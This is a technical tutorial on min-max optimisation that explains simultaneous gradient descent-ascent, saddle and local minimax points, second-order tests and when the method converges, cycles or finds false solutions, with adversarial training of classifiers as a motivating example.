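# Local and global solutions of min-max problems: what simultaneous gradient descent-ascent finds, and how hard the solutions are to compute

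## The min-max problem and the gradient method used on it

A min-max problem is an optimisation problem with two opposed players. One player chooses x to make a quantity f(x, y) small, and an opponent chooses y to make the same quantity large. The minimising player wants the x that does best against the strongest reply:

min over x of max over y of f(x, y).

John von Neumann proved the founding theorem on min-max problems in 1928, in his work on games. Several ways of training neural networks now involve solving such a problem.

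A classifier under attack is one example. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network that recognised 99.2% of the test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. When an attacker could shift every pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, a simple one-step attack cut the network's accuracy to 6.4%.

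They wrote the defence as a min-max problem. The defender chooses the network's weights θ. The attacker adds to each image a perturbation δ from an allowed set S. A loss L measures how badly the network does on the altered image, given its true label. The defender's problem is

min over θ of the average, over images, of max over δ in S of L(θ, image + δ, label).

In the general notation, x is the network's weights and y is the list of perturbations, one per training image. Since the attacker picks each perturbation separately, the average of the separate maxima equals the maximum of the average, so the problem has the form above. The inner maximisation is an attack on a fixed network, and the outer minimisation is training. Mądry and colleagues trained a network against a 40-step attacker, and the network classified 89.3% of the test images correctly under the strongest attack they tried.

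The defender cares about the worst-case value φ(x), the maximum of f(x, y) over all allowed y. If φ(x) is low, the loss is low under every allowed attack, including those nobody has devised yet. The loss under any particular attack is only a lower bound on φ(x), so a network that withstands one attack may still fail against a stronger one.

Many other problems share this structure. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces artificial samples and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* (Lee, Cho and Yun, 2024) also lists robust optimisation, reinforcement learning and training classifiers to rank positive cases above negative ones. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (Shugart and Altschuler, 2025) adds robust control, distributed optimisation and ordinary constrained optimisation,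 where the "opponent" sets the penalty for breaking each constraint.

### Terms from calculus and convexity

The gradient of f lists its rate of change in each coordinate and points in the direction of steepest increase. With two players, it splits into f_x for the minimiser's coordinates and f_y for the maximiser's. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives. Its block f_xx measures the curvature in x, f_yy measures the curvature in y, and f_xy measures how the slope in x changes as y changes. For f(x, y) = x² + 3xy − y², the gradient parts are f_x = 2x + 3y and f_y = 3x − 2y, and the blocks are f_xx = 2, f_xy = 3 and f_yy = −2.

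A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph, and concave if the line never runs above it. A function is strongly convex if it curves upward by at least some fixed amount μ > 0 in every direction. A function f(x, y) is convex-concave if it is convex in x for every fixed y and concave in y for every fixed x. The example above is convex-concave because f_xx is positive and f_yy is negative everywhere.

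Two further conditions limit how abruptly f can change. The function f is G-Lipschitz if moving a distance r changes its value by at most G·r, and L-smooth if moving a distance r changes its gradient by at most L·r. If f is smooth, the gradient at the start of a short step remains a good approximation throughout the step, though a larger L requires a shorter step.

Projection enforces constraints by replacing a point with the nearest point in a closed convex set. For example, if a coordinate must lie between −1 and 1, projection clips it to that range.

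### Gradient descent-ascent

Simultaneous gradient descent-ascent (GDA) extends gradient descent to two players. Each step moves x down its gradient and y up its gradient, with both gradients computed at the current pair:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − (η/γ) f_x(xₜ, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η f_y(xₜ, yₜ)

Here η is the maximiser's step size, and the step-size ratio γ is the maximiser's step size divided by the minimiser's. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020) analysed this form of the method in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* They note that for small η it behaves much like a method that takes γ ascent steps for every descent step.

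In the quadratic example with η = 0.1 and γ = 1, suppose the method starts from (1, 1). There f_x = 5 and f_y = 1, so the next pair is (0.5, 1.1). Each further step brings the pair about 15% closer to the solution, (0, 0).

If x must stay in a set X and y in a set Y, projected GDA takes the same two steps, then replaces the new x with the nearest point of X and the new y with the nearest point of Y. With both coordinates limited to values between −1 and 1, the step just computed would end at (0.5, 1). The method stops at a pair that the update leaves unchanged. The gradients need not be zero there, because a player at the edge of its set may take a step straight out of the set, which the projection undoes.

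Projection is more complicated under coupled constraints, where one player's allowed choices depend on the other's choice. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) project each player's update onto the choices allowed by the other's current position. The resulting pair can violate the joint constraint, so the paper also defines a version that projects the pair as a whole.

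Alternating GDA differs from simultaneous GDA only in that it evaluates the maximiser's gradient at the minimiser's new position, f_y(xₜ₊₁, yₜ). In the example, this reverses the maximiser's direction. At (0.5, 1), f_y is −0.5, so y moves down to 0.95 instead of up to 1.1. Practical training often alternates in this way, for example by updating a GAN's discriminator against the latest version of its generator.

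Danskin's theorem explains why the minimiser can follow f_x when the goal is to lower φ. If f is smooth and the best reply to x is unique, the gradient of φ at x equals f_x evaluated at x and that best reply. In the example, the best reply to x = 1 is y = 1.5, where f_x = 6.5, which is the slope of φ(x) = 13x²/4 at x = 1. GDA used 5 because y was 1. It avoids computing a best reply, but the accuracy of its gradient then depends on the opponent's current position. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practise it is closer to the theorem, since their attacker takes many steps before each update to the weights. They acknowledge that the theorem's conditions still fail, because their networks have kinks and their attacker finds only approximate best replies.

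### The convex-concave case

In a min-max problem, moving second never hurts and can help. Let ψ(y) be the minimum of f(x, y) over x, which is the value y guarantees the maximiser. For every pair, ψ(y) ≤ f(x, y) ≤ φ(x), so the largest ψ (the max-min value) never exceeds the smallest φ (the min-max value). The two values differ for f(x, y) = (x − y)² with x and y both between 0 and 1. If the minimiser moves second, it can choose x = y, which makes f equal 0. If it moves first, its best choice is x = 1/2, and the maximiser can then make f equal 1/4 by choosing y = 0 or y = 1.

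The minimax theorem gives conditions under which the difference disappears. Von Neumann proved it for functions linear in each player's choice, where each player picks a probability distribution over finitely many actions, as in rock-paper-scissors. *On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) extended it to convex, compact sets of choices and to any f that is quasi-convex in the minimiser's variable and quasi-concave in the maximiser's, with a weak form of continuity in each. Quasi-convex means that, for every level c, the points where f is at most c form a convex set, so every convex function is quasi-convex. A corollary requires only one of the two sets to be compact. The theorem does not cover the example (x − y)² because it is not quasi-concave in y.

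When the two values are equal, it does not matter which player moves first. Suppose a minimises φ, b maximises ψ, and φ(a) = ψ(b). Since f(a, b) lies between φ(a) and ψ(b), all three numbers are equal, and neither player can gain by moving alone from (a, b). Such a pair is a saddle point, or Nash equilibrium, of the game.

The same inequality gives a test for any proposed pair (x, y). The gap φ(x) − ψ(y) is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the pair is a saddle point. If the gap is 0.01, then φ(x) is within 0.01 of the best achievable worst case. In the convex-concave case, computing φ(x) and computing ψ(y) are both convex problems that standard methods can solve, so a user can check an answer without trusting the method that produced it.

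Finding the saddle point is also fast. The survey of known rates in *Projection-Free Algorithms for Nonsmooth Stochastic Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* (Giang-Tran and Shafiee, 2026) shows that for smooth f, several methods reach accuracy ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, which is optimal. One of them, the extragradient method, takes a trial GDA step, computes the gradients at the trial pair, and uses them to move from the original pair. If f is not smooth, projected descent-ascent needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². Ignoring constants, an accuracy of 0.001 takes about a thousand steps in the smooth case and a million in the nonsmooth case.

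Even on convex-concave problems, plain GDA can fail to converge with ordinary step sizes, as it does on f(x, y) = xy. Shugart and Altschuler point out that the guarantee for projected descent-ascent covers only the average of all the pairs visited. They also proved that plain GDA converges on smooth convex-concave problems if some of its step sizes are negative, so the failure is partly due to how they are usually chosen.

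When f is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, ordinary GDA converges, and Lee and colleagues worked out how fast. Let κ_x and κ_y be the ratios of largest to smallest curvature for each player, and let κ_xy measure how strongly the players interact. Simultaneous GDA needs a number of steps proportional to κ_x + κ_y + κ_xy². For alternating GDA, they proved a bound proportional to κ_x + κ_y + κ_xy(√κ_x + √κ_y). If all three ratios are 100, these expressions equal 10,200 and 2,200, ignoring constants. The interaction between the players slows the simultaneous method much more than the difficulty of either player's own problem does.

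### Neural networks, and the contrast with minimisation

A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. Swapping two hidden units, with all their connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so a good setting of the weights has many equally good rearrangements. If the loss were convex, the midpoint between two of them would be at least as good. But at the midpoint between a setting and its swapped version, the two units are identical, and the loss is usually higher. The attacker's problem is not concave either. When Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from many random points around the same image, they found many separate local maxima, though with similar loss values.

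Without convexity and concavity, the minimax theorem no longer applies. The order of play can change the answer, and a saddle point may not exist. The test is no longer practical either, because computing φ(x) now requires finding the global maximum of a function that can have many local maxima. A weak attacker falls short of the global maximum, so the computed gap is smaller than the true gap.

Losing convexity does much less damage in plain minimisation. Consider projected gradient descent on a single L-smooth function f(x) with step size 1/L. Daskalakis and colleagues include the standard proof that every step lowers f by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance moved:

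f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − (L/2)‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖²

The total fall cannot exceed f(x₀) − f_min, the starting value minus the lowest value, so the method can take only a limited number of long steps. Within 2L(f(x₀) − f_min)/ε² steps, it reaches a point from which the next step would move at most ε/L. Such a point is stationary to within tolerance ε. With L = 10, a possible fall of 1 and ε = 0.1, this takes at most 2,000 steps, whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion. The point may be far from the global minimum, but in the training of single networks such points have generally proved good enough.

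The proof does not carry over to two players, because it relies on a quantity that every step lowers. In a min-max problem the minimiser's steps push f down and the maximiser's push it up, so the value of f is a poor measure of progress, and a sequence of moves that each improve the mover's position can return to its start. φ cannot easily replace f, because GDA never computes φ and follows its slope only when y is a best reply. In practice, gradient descent between several learners is cyclic or chaotic, and getting a good solution out of it is a hard engineering challenge, according to the lecture slides for MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2023). Part of the difficulty comes from the problem itself, since Daskalakis and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid it under coupled constraints.

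Anyone who uses GDA on such a problem therefore faces four questions that are settled automatically in the convex-concave case. The first is whether to look for a pair from which neither player would move or an x with a low worst-case value, and whether a local version of either is enough. The second is what GDA finds, if it stops at all, and whether that is the kind of point the user wanted. The third is how to test a proposed solution when the gap is too hard to compute. The fourth is what GDA or any other algorithm can guarantee in advance, and for which functions and constraints.

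## Choosing what counts as a solution

The definition of a solution depends on which player moves first and how far each player may move. In the definitions below, (a, b) is the candidate pair, X is the set of the minimiser's allowed choices, and Y is the set of the maximiser's.

### Saddle points and global minimax points

A saddle point is a pair (a, b) such that, for every x in X and every y in Y,

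f(a, y) ≤ f(a, b) ≤ f(x, b).

The left inequality means that b is a best reply to a, and the right one means that a is a best reply to b. Each player takes the other's choice as fixed.

A global minimax point has the same left inequality but a weaker right one:

f(a, y) ≤ f(a, b) ≤ max over y′ in Y of f(x, y′).

Here a minimiser considering a switch from a to x expects the opponent to reply to x. The middle term equals φ(a) and the last is φ(x), so a minimises the worst-case value. Game theorists call such a pair a Stackelberg equilibrium, with the minimiser moving first.

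The function f(x, y) = sin(x + y), defined for all real x and y, has global minimax points but no saddle point. Jin and colleagues use it to show that even a very well-behaved function can lack a saddle point. Both slopes must be zero at a saddle point, which happens only where f is 1 or −1. The minimiser can lower f by any small move from a point where f is 1, and the maximiser can raise it by any small move from a point where f is −1, so f has no local or global saddle point. The maximum of f over y, φ(x), is 1 for every x, so any pair with f = 1 is a global minimax point.

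More generally, a global minimax point exists whenever f is continuous and both sets are closed and bounded. Its x must minimise φ, but its y can be any best reply to that x. For f(x, y) = xy on the whole plane, φ(0) is 0 and φ is infinite everywhere else, so (0, 7) is a global minimax point. It is not a saddle point, because with y fixed at 7, making x negative lowers f. This does not matter to a user who only wants an x with the best worst case.

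A pair is a saddle point exactly when it solves the problem in both orders of play. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2022), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, show that each order can have a solution even when no pair solves both. Their example is x⁴/4 − x²/2 + xy, where the minimiser chooses x and the maximiser chooses y. If the minimiser moves first, its best choice is x = 0, with value 0. If the maximiser moves first, its best choice is y = 0, and the minimiser replies with x = 1 or x = −1, for a value of −1/4.

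### Who moves first

The right solution concept depends on what each player knows when it chooses. In adversarial training, the attacker studies a finished network, so the defender should aim for a global minimax point. A GAN has the same order in theory. The generator is chosen first, and the discriminator is the best available one against that generator. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems*, agree with Jin and colleagues that most machine learning applications are sequential in this way.

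A GAN suffers from mode collapse when its generator produces only a few kinds of sample. Chae, Kim and Kim (2023), in *Two-Timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points*, cite the view that this happens because training has found a solution of the max-min problem instead of the intended min-max problem. In the max-min problem, the generator is optimized against a fixed discriminator, and the optimum may be to produce only the sample that the discriminator rates most realistic.

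Simultaneous play is the right model when each player must commit without seeing the other's choice, as when a patrol and a smuggler pick their routes on the same night. A saddle point then describes a stable outcome. If none exists, the players can randomise. In the game sin(x + y), the minimiser can toss a coin to choose between x = 0 and x = π, which gives sin(y) or −sin(y) and averages to 0 for every y. The maximiser can also guarantee an average of 0 by tossing its own coin to choose between y = 0 and y = π, so neither player gains by changing its strategy. Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that such a randomised equilibrium exists for every continuous f on closed, bounded sets, so the order of play no longer affects the value when players can randomise.

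Randomising helps a defender only if the attacker has to commit before the random draw. It can also require a lot of computation. Jin and colleagues proved that the minimiser can get within ε of the equilibrium value by drawing at random from a finite list of choices whose length is proportional to d(GD/ε)² log(GD/ε). Here d is the number of coordinates of y, G is the Lipschitz constant of f and D bounds the diameter of both sets. With d = 10, GD = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 2,300 choices, ignoring the constant. If each choice is a neural network, few users would have the resources to train them all.

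### Local versions

Finding a global minimax point is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Minimising a single nonconvex function is also NP-hard in general, and there users settle for a local minimum. With two players, it is less obvious what "local" should mean.

The simplest answer restricts both players to small moves. A local saddle point is a pair (a, b) for which some δ > 0 exists such that

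f(a, y) ≤ f(a, b) ≤ f(x, b)

for every x within δ of a and every y within δ of b. Like the global version, this definition ignores the order of play, and sin(x + y) has no such point.

Jin and colleagues proposed a definition that lets the maximiser reply. A pair (a, b) is a local minimax point if there are a δ₀ > 0 and a function h, with h(δ) → 0 as δ → 0, such that for every δ up to δ₀,

f(a, y) ≤ f(a, b) ≤ max of f(x, y′) over all y′ within h(δ) of b

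for every x within δ of a and every y within δ of b. The maximiser's reply radius h(δ) may be much larger than the minimiser's move δ. But it must shrink to zero along with δ, so that only the shape of f very close to the pair matters.

An example from Ma and colleagues shows how the opponent's reply affects what counts as a solution. In fair classification, the designer wants to minimise a classifier's loss on the category it handles worst, and the opponent puts weights on the categories. Suppose there are two categories, with losses −x³ + x and −x³, and let y, between 0 and 1, be the weight on the first. The weighted loss is then f(x, y) = −x³ + xy. At (0, 0) all the weight is on the second category, and the designer can lower the loss by raising x, so the pair is not a local saddle point. But if x rises to 0.1, the loss falls only to −0.001, and the opponent can restore it to 0 by shifting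 a weight of 0.01 to the first category. The pair is a local minimax point because that definition allows for the opponent's reply.

This protection is limited, because an opponent who can shift at most r of the weight can undo a rise in x only up to √r. With r = 0.01, x = 0 is the best choice only among values of x up to 0.1, and that range shrinks with r. Zhang and colleagues proved that, when f is continuous, this shrinking is exactly what distinguishes local minimax points that are not local saddle points. At a local saddle point, a is the best choice within one fixed neighbourhood, however small the reply radius.

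In 1974, Yurii Evtushenko proposed a local definition that accepts a pair if it is a global minimax point of the problem restricted to some neighbourhood of the pair. Jin and colleagues point out that the neighbourhood may be large, so points far away can affect whether a pair qualifies. For example, let f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos(y), with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π. At x = 0, f has two equally high peaks, at y = −π and y = π. Raising x raises the peak near π and lowering x raises the one near −π, so x = 0 is the minimiser's best choice and (0, −π) meets Evtushenko's definition. If y is instead limited to between −2π and 0, only the peak near −π remains, and raising x lowers it. The pair then no longer qualifies, although f has not changed anywhere near it. Every local minimax point meets Evtushenko's definition, but some points that meet it are not local minimax points.

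Jin and colleagues' own definition puts no limit on how fast the reply radius may grow relative to the minimiser's move. Consider f(x, y) = −x² + xy³ at the origin. If the minimiser moves to x = 0.001, the maximiser must move to y = 0.1 to bring f back to 0. If the minimiser moves to x = 0.000001, the maximiser must move to y = 0.01, which is 10,000 times as far. The origin is still a local minimax point, because the replies shrink to zero as the minimiser's moves do.

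Ma and colleagues introduced a stricter class, calm local minimax points, that excludes such cases. A local minimax point is calm if h(δ) = Mδ works for some constant M, which means the maximiser never has to move more than M times as far as the minimiser is allowed to. They found that the local minimax points in many published examples are calm. Calm points are also easier to recognise from derivatives.

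### First-order stationary points and approximate equilibria

A much weaker condition uses only slopes. A pair (a, b) is a first-order stationary point if neither player has an allowed direction in which f improves at a first-order rate. When X and Y are convex, this means

f_x(a, b)·(x − a) ≥ 0 ≥ f_y(a, b)·(y − b)

for every x in X and every y in Y. In the interior of both sets, both parts of the gradient must be zero. In practice the condition comes with a tolerance ε for the remaining rate of improvement.

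The gradient of f(x, y) = x − y is never zero, but (0, 0) is first-order stationary on the unit square because each player could improve only by decreasing their variable below 0, which is outside the square. Daskalakis and colleagues reserve the name "stationary point" for points where the gradient is close to zero, and proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a function on a cube has one. Projected GDA always has a fixed point when f is smooth and the sets are closed, bounded and convex, because Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a continuous map from such a set into itself has one.

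Daskalakis and colleagues also work with a notion based on the values of f. A pair (a, b) is an approximate local min-max equilibrium, for given ε and δ, if

f(a, b) < f(x, b) + ε for every allowed x within δ of a, and

f(a, b) > f(a, y) − ε for every allowed y within δ of b.

In words, neither player can gain ε by moving at most δ alone. If f is L-smooth and δ is below √(2ε/L), every first-order stationary point qualifies, whatever the shape of f around it, because a move of length δ from such a point gains at most Lδ²/2. For example, suppose x is chosen to minimize y² − x² and y to maximize it. At the origin both players have made their worst possible choice, since each could gain by moving in either direction. But L = 2 here, so with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.09 neither can gain more than 0.0081, and the origin counts as an equilibrium.

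Two bodies of research therefore use nearly the same words for different things. In work that follows Jin and colleagues, a "local minimax point" is one where the minimiser's choice is locally best after allowing for the maximiser's nearby replies. In work on computational complexity, a "local min-max equilibrium" with small δ is close to a first-order stationary point. The word "solution" is also ambiguous. Daskalakis and colleagues say that (x − y)² on the unit square has no min-max solution, by which they mean a saddle point, but it does have global minimax points. To interpret a claim that an algorithm finds local min-max points, or that none can, a reader needs to know which inequalities define them.

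### How the notions are related

The table assumes that f is smooth and that X and Y are closed, bounded, convex and independent of each other.

| Kind of point | What else such a point must be | Does one always exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Saddle point | Every other kind in this table | No |
| Global minimax point | None of the other kinds | Yes |
| Local saddle point | Calm local minimax point, local minimax point, first-order stationary point | No |
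| Calm local minimax point | Local minimax point, first-order stationary point | No |
| Local minimax point | First-order stationary point | No |
| First-order stationary point | Approximate local min-max equilibrium, if δ < √(2ε/L) | Yes |
| Approximate local min-max equilibrium | First-order stationary point, up to a tolerance set by ε, δ and L | Yes, if δ < √(2ε/L) |

The function (x − y)² on the unit square has no solution of the four kinds marked "No". For a fixed x, the maximiser's local maxima lie only at the ends, y = 0 and y = 1. Suppose the maximiser is at y = 0. A small reply radius keeps it from reaching the other end, so the minimiser can lower f by moving x towards 0. But at x = 0, y = 0 is no longer a local maximum. The first-order stationary points are the pairs with x = y, which are useless to a minimiser who moves first. At (0, 0), for instance, f is 0, but the worst case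 for x = 0 is 1.

When the opponent replies after x is fixed, a global minimax point gives x full protection. Such a point always exists, but it may be too hard to find and need not be stationary. A first-order stationary point also always exists but may give no protection. A local minimax point is the natural compromise, but there may not be one. Jin and colleagues proved that one exists if, for every x, each local maximum in y is also a global maximum and f is strongly concave in y around it. Every global minimax point is then also a local minimax point.

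A function can have a local minimax point without having a global one. Zhang and colleagues give the example x³ − x − y², which has a local minimax point at x = 1/√3, y = 0, but no global one because φ(x) = x³ − x falls without limit as x becomes more negative. They also warn against drawing general lessons from quadratic functions, the usual source of small examples. In unconstrained quadratic problems, but not in general, every local minimax point is also global, and a saddle point exists whenever both orders of play have a solution.

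### Second-order tests

At an interior point where the gradient is zero, the second derivatives often settle which kind of point it is. A symmetric matrix is positive definite if it describes upward curvature in every direction, and negative definite if the curvature is downward in every direction. Both of the following tests require f_yy to be negative definite, so that b is a local maximum for the maximiser. They differ in what they require of x:

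- If f_xx is positive definite, the point is a strict local saddle point.
- If f_xx − f_xy f_yy⁻¹ f_yx is positive definite, where f_yx is the transpose of f_xy, the point is a strict local minimax point.

The longer expression is the curvature that the minimiser faces once the maximiser has replied. If the minimiser moves by a small amount u, the maximiser's best reply, to second order, is to move by −f_yy⁻¹ f_yx u. The second-order approximation of f then changes by ½ u·(f_xx − f_xy f_yy⁻¹ f_yx)u. Since f_yy is negative definite, the reply can only add to the curvature, so every strict local saddle point also passes the second test. The reply is also linear in u, which is why strict local minimax points are calm.

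Jin and colleagues illustrate the difference with −x² + 5xy − y² at the origin, where f_xx = −2, f_xy = 5 and f_yy = −2. The origin fails the first test because f_xx is negative. The expression in the second test is −2 + 25/2 = 10.5, which is positive, so the origin is a strict local minimax point. If the minimiser moves to x = 0.1 and y stays at 0, f falls to −0.01, but the best reply, y = 0.25, raises f to 0.0525. In general the best reply to x is y = 2.5x, so φ(x) = 5.25x², whose second derivative is 10.5, as in the second test.

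The tests can also rule a point out. A point cannot be a local saddle point if f_xx has a negative eigenvalue, meaning downward curvature in some direction, or if f_yy has a positive one. A positive eigenvalue of f_yy also rules out a local minimax point, as does a negative eigenvalue of the longer expression when f_yy is negative definite. A zero eigenvalue is inconclusive. For example, the longer expression for f = sin(x + y) is −1 + 1 = 0 at a point where f = 1. The definition shows that this is a local minimax point, because the maximiser can cancel any move in x with an equal and opposite move in y.

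The harder case is when f_yy is singular, so f has no curvature in some direction of y and f_yy has no inverse. Chae and colleagues note that such points can arise when training over-parameterised networks, which have more weights than they need. The functions below all have zero gradient at the origin. The first two have the same second derivatives there, as do the last two.

| Function | f_xx, f_xy, f_yy at the origin | Is the origin a local minimax point? |
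|---|---|---|
| −x² + 2xy | −2, 2, 0 | Yes, and it is calm |
| −x² + 2xy + y⁴ | −2, 2, 0 | No |
| −x² + xy³ | −2, 0, 0 | Yes, but it is not calm |
| −x² | −2, 0, 0 | No |

No test based on second derivatives alone can give the right answer for all four functions. *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) works through the first. If the minimiser moves to x, the maximiser's reply y = x/2 brings f back to 0, so M = 1/2 is enough. Adding y⁴ makes the origin a local minimum in y, so the maximiser would leave it immediately.

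Replacing the missing inverse with a pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only in the directions where it is not zero, gives −2 for −x² + 2xy and would wrongly reject the origin. Zhang and colleagues criticised Jin and colleagues' necessary condition for overlooking such cases. In −x² + xy³, a maximiser with reply radius r can add |x|r³ to f. For small enough x, this outweighs the loss of x² because it is proportional to |x|. The curvature therefore matters only along what Zhang and colleagues call critical directions, in which the best value within a small reply radius has zero slope. Jin and colleagues credit Zhang and Yu with finding a fault in an earlier version of their condition. The current version uses the longer expression only where f_yy is negative definite.

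Chae and colleagues found a condition that covers singular f_yy, but it requires the point to be calm. The condition applies the pseudo-inverse expression only to moves u for which f_yx u lies in the range of f_yy. After any other move, f slopes in a y direction where it has no second-order curvature, and the maximiser gains more by following that slope than is lost from the curvature in x. For −x² + 2xy, f_yx u is outside the range of f_yy for every nonzero u, so there is nothing to check and the origin passes. The origin of −x² + xy³ fails, even though it is a local minimax point. Chae and colleagues accept this, and suggest treating calmness as a refinement of the definition.

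A point can pass the condition without being a solution. For f(x, y) = −x² + 2xy + y⁴, the origin passes because the second derivatives there are the same as those of −x² + 2xy. But f(0, 0) is 0 and f(0, 0.1) is 0.0001, so the maximiser can increase f by changing y. When f_yy is singular or nearly so, a user should therefore compare f at b with its values at nearby y as well as inspecting the derivatives. Hu and Simchi-Levi's algorithm includes the same kind of comparison.

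## Running the method with equal step sizes: convergence, cycling and false solutions

Second-order tests classify a stationary point but do not show whether GDA will reach it. In the simplest version of GDA, both players use the same step size η, so γ = 1. A run may then converge to a solution, converge to a point that is not a solution, cycle forever or grow without bound.

### The bilinear example

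For f(x, y) = xy on the whole plane, the origin is the only stationary point and the only saddle point. The slopes are f_x = y and f_y = x, so each step is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηyₜ

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + ηxₜ

Squaring both lines and adding them cancels the cross terms and leaves

xₜ₊₁² + yₜ₊₁² = (1 + η²)(xₜ² + yₜ²).

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of about 1.64 over 100 steps. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) use this calculation in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization* to show that GDA can diverge from a genuine saddle point.

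A smaller step slows the growth but does not stop it. One turn around the origin takes about 2π/η steps and multiplies the distance by about e^(πη). With η = 0.1 that is 37% growth every 63 steps, and with η = 0.01 it is 3% every 628 steps, so the path looks like a closed loop on a plot. If the step sizes shrink quickly enough, the growth is limited but the circling continues. With a step size of 1/t at step t, for example, the distance grows 1.92-fold in total and the circling becomes ever slower. Constraining x and y to stay between −1 and 1 does not help much either, because projected GDA ends up on a loop of radius about 1.

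This run shows why the value of f is a poor measure of progress. Here f changes sign four times in each turn, each time passing through 0, its value at the saddle point. According to the slides from MIT, even when a run does not cycle, the value of f may not show how far the run is from its end. The length of the gradient is more useful. Here it equals the distance from the origin, so it grows steadily. With constraints, the corresponding measure is the distance that one projected step moves the pair, divided by η.

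The average of the pairs visited is closer to the solution than the pairs themselves. If a run starts at distance 1 from the origin and uses η = 0.1, the average over the first 100 steps lies within 0.27 of the origin. But averaging helps little in nonconvex problems such as training neural networks.

### The stability test

Close to a stationary point, the gradients are nearly linear in the displacement u from that point, so a GDA step is approximately

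uₜ₊₁ = (I + ηH)uₜ.

The Jacobian of the update, its matrix of first derivatives, is I + ηH. Here I is the identity matrix, and H has −f_xx and −f_xy in its top row and f_yx and f_yy in its bottom row.

The eigenvalues of H determine what happens next. A complex pair a ± bi corresponds to a spiral, where b sets the speed of rotation and a negative a pulls the run inwards. Each step multiplies the part of u that belongs to an eigenvalue λ by 1 + ηλ, and

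|1 + ηλ|² = 1 + 2η Re(λ) + η²|λ|²,

where Re(λ) is the real part. This gives the following test:

- If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, GDA converges from all nearby starts, provided that η is below −2Re(λ)/|λ|² for each of them.
- If some eigenvalue has a positive real part, the point is unstable for every η.
- If some eigenvalue is purely imaginary and not zero, the point is also unstable for every η, but the growth per step is only of order η².
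- If an eigenvalue is zero and the others have negative real parts, the test does not settle the matter.

For f = xy, the eigenvalues are ±i, which explains the slow outward spiral. For x² + 3xy − y², the convex-concave example used earlier, they are −2 ± 3i, so GDA converges if η is below 4/13, or about 0.31. With η = 0.1, the multiplier has size |0.8 + 0.3i| = 0.854, so each step shrinks the distance to the solution by about 15%, as seen earlier.

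When each player has a single variable, the condition for convergence at small η reduces to two inequalities:

f_xx > f_yy and f_xy² > f_xx f_yy.

A diverging run does not prove that the nearby stationary point is unstable at smaller steps. For f(x, y) = 0.005x² + xy − 0.005y², the Jacobian of the GDA direction (−∂f/∂x, ∂f/∂y) has eigenvalues −0.01 ± i. With η = 0.1, the distance from the origin grows by 0.4% per step, which is hard to tell from the 0.5% for xy. But GDA converges on this function once η is below 0.02, whereas it doesn't converge on xy at any step size. Convergence is slow even at the best step size, about 0.01, where halving the distance takes some 14,000 steps, because the interaction between x and y is much stronger than the curvature in either variable.

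### Convergence to a false solution

The function f(x, y) = 3x² + 5xy + y² has f_xx = 6, f_xy = 5 and f_yy = 2 at the origin, so H has rows (−6, −5) and (5, 2). Its eigenvalues have sum −4 and product 13, so they are −2 ± 3i, the same as for x² + 3xy − y². GDA therefore converges to the origin for every η below 4/13. With η = 0.1, a run from (1, 1) first moves out to a distance of 2.37 from the origin, then spirals in, and is about 0.001 away after 50 steps.

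The min-max problem has no solution, because φ(x) is infinite for every x, but nothing in the run indicates this. The gradient shrinks to zero, f settles down, and runs from other starts end at the same point. Since f(0, y) = y², the maximiser has ended up at its worst possible reply to x = 0, and it could raise f without bound by moving in either direction.

The minimiser's reactions stop y from growing without bound. If x stayed at 0, each step would multiply y by 1 + 2η. But when y is positive, the minimiser lowers x. Once x is below −0.4y, the maximiser's slope, 5x + 2y, is negative, so the maximiser moves y back towards 0. A maximiser who chose y after x was fixed would not face this reaction.

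The origin does solve the max-min problem, in which the maximiser commits to y first. The minimiser's best reply is x = −5y/6, which gives f = −13y²/12, so the maximiser's best choice is y = 0. GDA with equal step sizes has found the max-min solution, although the user asked for the min-max one. The update formula is the same for both problems, so it does not depend on who moves first.

GDA can also converge to a local minimax point that is not a saddle point. Daskalakis and Panageas give the example −x²/8 + 0.6xy − y²/2, where the eigenvalues at the origin are −0.2 and −0.55. The origin is not a local saddle point, because the minimiser could lower f by changing x alone. But the maximiser's best reply to x is y = 0.6x, which gives φ(x) = 0.055x². The origin minimises φ, so it is the solution when the minimiser moves first.

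With one variable per player, and f_xx and f_yy both nonzero, every point where all the eigenvalues have negative real parts is a strict local solution for at least one order of play. With more variables, this is no longer true. Jin and colleagues construct a counterexample by adding together two separate games, which for equal step sizes are

x₁² + 2x₁y₁ + y₁²/2 and −x₂²/2 + 2x₂y₂ − y₂².

GDA converges to the origin in both games. The origin is a solution of the game with x₁ and y₁ only if the maximiser moves first, and of the game with x₂ and y₂ only if the minimiser moves first. It is not a solution of the combined game for either order.

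*On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) describes a family of functions, (a/2)x² + bxy + (c/2)y² with a > c > 0 and b² > ac, for which GDA converges to a point that is not a local saddle point. The function 3x² + 5xy + y² belongs to this family, with a = 6, b = 5 and c = 2. Because the conditions are strict inequalities, the problem persists under small changes to f, so these cases are not rare coincidences.

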